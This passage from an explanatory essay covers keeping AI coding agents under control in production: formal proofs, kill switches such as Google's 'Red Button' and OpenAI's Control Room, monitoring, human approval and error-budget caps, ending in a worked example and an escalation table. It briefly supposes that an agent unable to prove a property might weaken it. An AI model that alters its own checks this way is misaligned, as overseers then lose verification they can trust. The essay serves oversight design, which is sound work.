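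But each proof covers only a specific claim. One of the October proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't show that their answers are correct.

*Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS project that looks for faults in programs that do many things at once. Even one round of Paxos, a method that lets several machines agree on a value, can happen in more than 90,000 different orders with only three machines. The project combines language models with automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a program can do. Brooker reports over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, including race conditions like the one behind the DynamoDB outage. The bugs were concentrated in error-handling code, which runs rarely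 but matters a great deal during an outage.

These bugs ranged from ones that might lose a few bits of data to ones that could take a whole system offline, so their total is a poor guide to how many outages the fixes will prevent. Project C2 searches for existing defects, so a team would have to repeat the search as the code changes to stop new ones from accumulating.

The hardest part may be choosing the properties. A proof that the shop never charges twice for one order doesn't rule out charging the wrong amount, and it probably assumes something about how the payment service behaves. People should approve any edit to the properties, since an agent that can't prove one might weaken it instead.

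### Stopping every agent

When a team sees something wrong and doesn't know which agent is responsible, it may need to stop every agent. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' permission to act without approval.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a similar system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails, so they can't keep running unsupervised.

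Deciding to halt changes usually takes longer than halting them. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and must pause the activity if nobody can dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. A team with the same limits that makes 2,000 changes a day could make about 83 more in that hour. OpenAI's monitoring systems use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor. These systems oversee research, so they provide little evidence about agents that maintain an online shop.

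Halting agents also has risks. If the agents also add capacity when traffic rises, halting them could make the shop fail at its next busy hour. An agent that stops halfway through converting prices to cents could leave half the records in each format. Teams therefore need to practise halting agents on an ordinary day, starting with one component, and make sure that people or simpler programs can take over the essential work.

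A halt doesn't remove the harmful changes that are already live. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports the view of AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake". That is a good argument against having only a brake, but a team still has good reason to include one, since Knight Capital's unwanted trading went on for 45 minutes.

### Should a person approve each change?

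Some people want a human to approve agents' changes before they go live. The best argument is that some mistakes are irreversible, and a reviewer may know something that the agent doesn't and its tests don't cover. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers' experience. It reports that Amazon added such reviews after its March 2026 outages, but Amazon has denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

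Reviewing every change is difficult when there are so many. Spending five minutes on each of 2,000 changes would take 21 people a full working day. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that people reviewing this many changes line by line would tire and approve everything. They want people to review designs and policies before agents write the code.

Brandwine objects that approval fails with repetition, even when reviewers have enough time. People asked to approve agents' actions start well, he said, then do an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less careful after weeks of false ones. Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, whether or not they approved each step.

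AWS's formal position, which is more moderate, is that people should decide on high-consequence actions, such as altering valuable live data or moving money. For other work, AWS recommends that a company record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the records show that the person and the agent agree consistently over time, people can switch to checking the agent's actions afterwards, and switch back if results get worse.

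Brandwine's account fits the research on rare faults, but it is based on experience and analogy rather than measurements of how quickly code approvals get worse. Holding someone responsible after an outage also doesn't prevent it, and a person who answers for hundreds of agents may be blamed for a fault that nobody could reasonably have noticed. Amazon's advice is also inconsistent, since AWS recommends requiring approval of pull requests to stop agents from spreading flawed patterns.

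Another response is to accept that some bad changes will get through, and to find and fix them quickly. Majors argues that people are bad at spotting small details and that only the live system shows how software behaves, but does not advise teams to drop review. Google now uses AI to group customers' complaints and detect outages that its ordinary monitoring misses. In a controlled comparison, engineers who were given an AI-written guess at the cause of an incident took 10% less time on average to stop its harm. Automatically assembled dashboards cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they supported.

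These gains are small compared with the growth in the number of changes. With the same total downtime, a company can have 11% more incidents if they are 10% shorter, and 79% more if they are 44% shorter. Google expects up to four times as many changes. At that level, incidents would have to be 75% shorter to keep downtime the same, assuming the risk per change stayed the same. Fast recovery also can't retrieve a leaked password or help with a defect that nobody has noticed.

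Approval seems worthwhile when a mistake would be irreversible and there are few enough decisions for people to think about each one. For most other changes, limits on the total and fast recovery are more promising than having a person approve changes all day. People could also approve decisions about the limits, such as doubling an agent's daily cap or restarting agents after a freeze. These decisions come up only a few times a month, but each affects thousands of changes.

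### A team with 2,000 agent changes a day

Suppose the shop has grown and its agents now make 2,000 changes a day, or 60,000 in 30 days. It sets aside 13.2 minutes of its error budget for network failures and changes made by people, which leaves 30 minutes for agents. It has 20 cells, and a typical incident lasts six minutes.

At Meta's rate of two harmful changes per thousand, the agents would cause 120 incidents a month. If each one took down the whole shop, total downtime would be 720 minutes, or 24 times the agents' share. If each stayed within one cell, the total would be 36 minutes. But if one incident in 20 spread to every cell, the total would rise to about 70 minutes, and those six incidents would cause half of that downtime. This team should slow down immediately and work on the boundaries between its cells.

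If only one change in 2,000 causes an incident, the agents cause 30 a month. With the same share spreading to every cell, they use about 18 minutes on average and overspend in about one month in 15. The team could get the same result at Meta's rate by cutting back to 500 changes a day. Either way, it can reasonably continue until one of these things happens:

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
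| Agents have used 15 of their 30 minutes | Halve every agent's cap |
| Agents have used all 30 minutes | Allow only urgent repairs and security fixes |
| Two incidents spread between cells by the same route | Release changes to one cell only until engineers close that route |
| Auditors find the same mistake twice in a week | Pause that model version on similar tasks and search the records for more copies |
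| Memory use is 20% above the baseline | Assign agents only to work that reduces it |
| Customers lose data or pay twice | Halt all agents until a person decides to restart them |
| A practice halt fails | Run agents only while engineers are on duty, until a practice succeeds |

People would still approve in advance any change that deletes data, alters permissions or edits the tests and limits. If these are 2% of changes, that makes 40 decisions a day. At 15 minutes each, they take ten hours, the same as 20 random audits. Two or three engineers could do both jobs.

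Thurgood's policy sends disagreements about the error budget to the chief technology officer. The shop could do the same with disagreements about its caps, so that the people waiting for a release can't raise them on their own.
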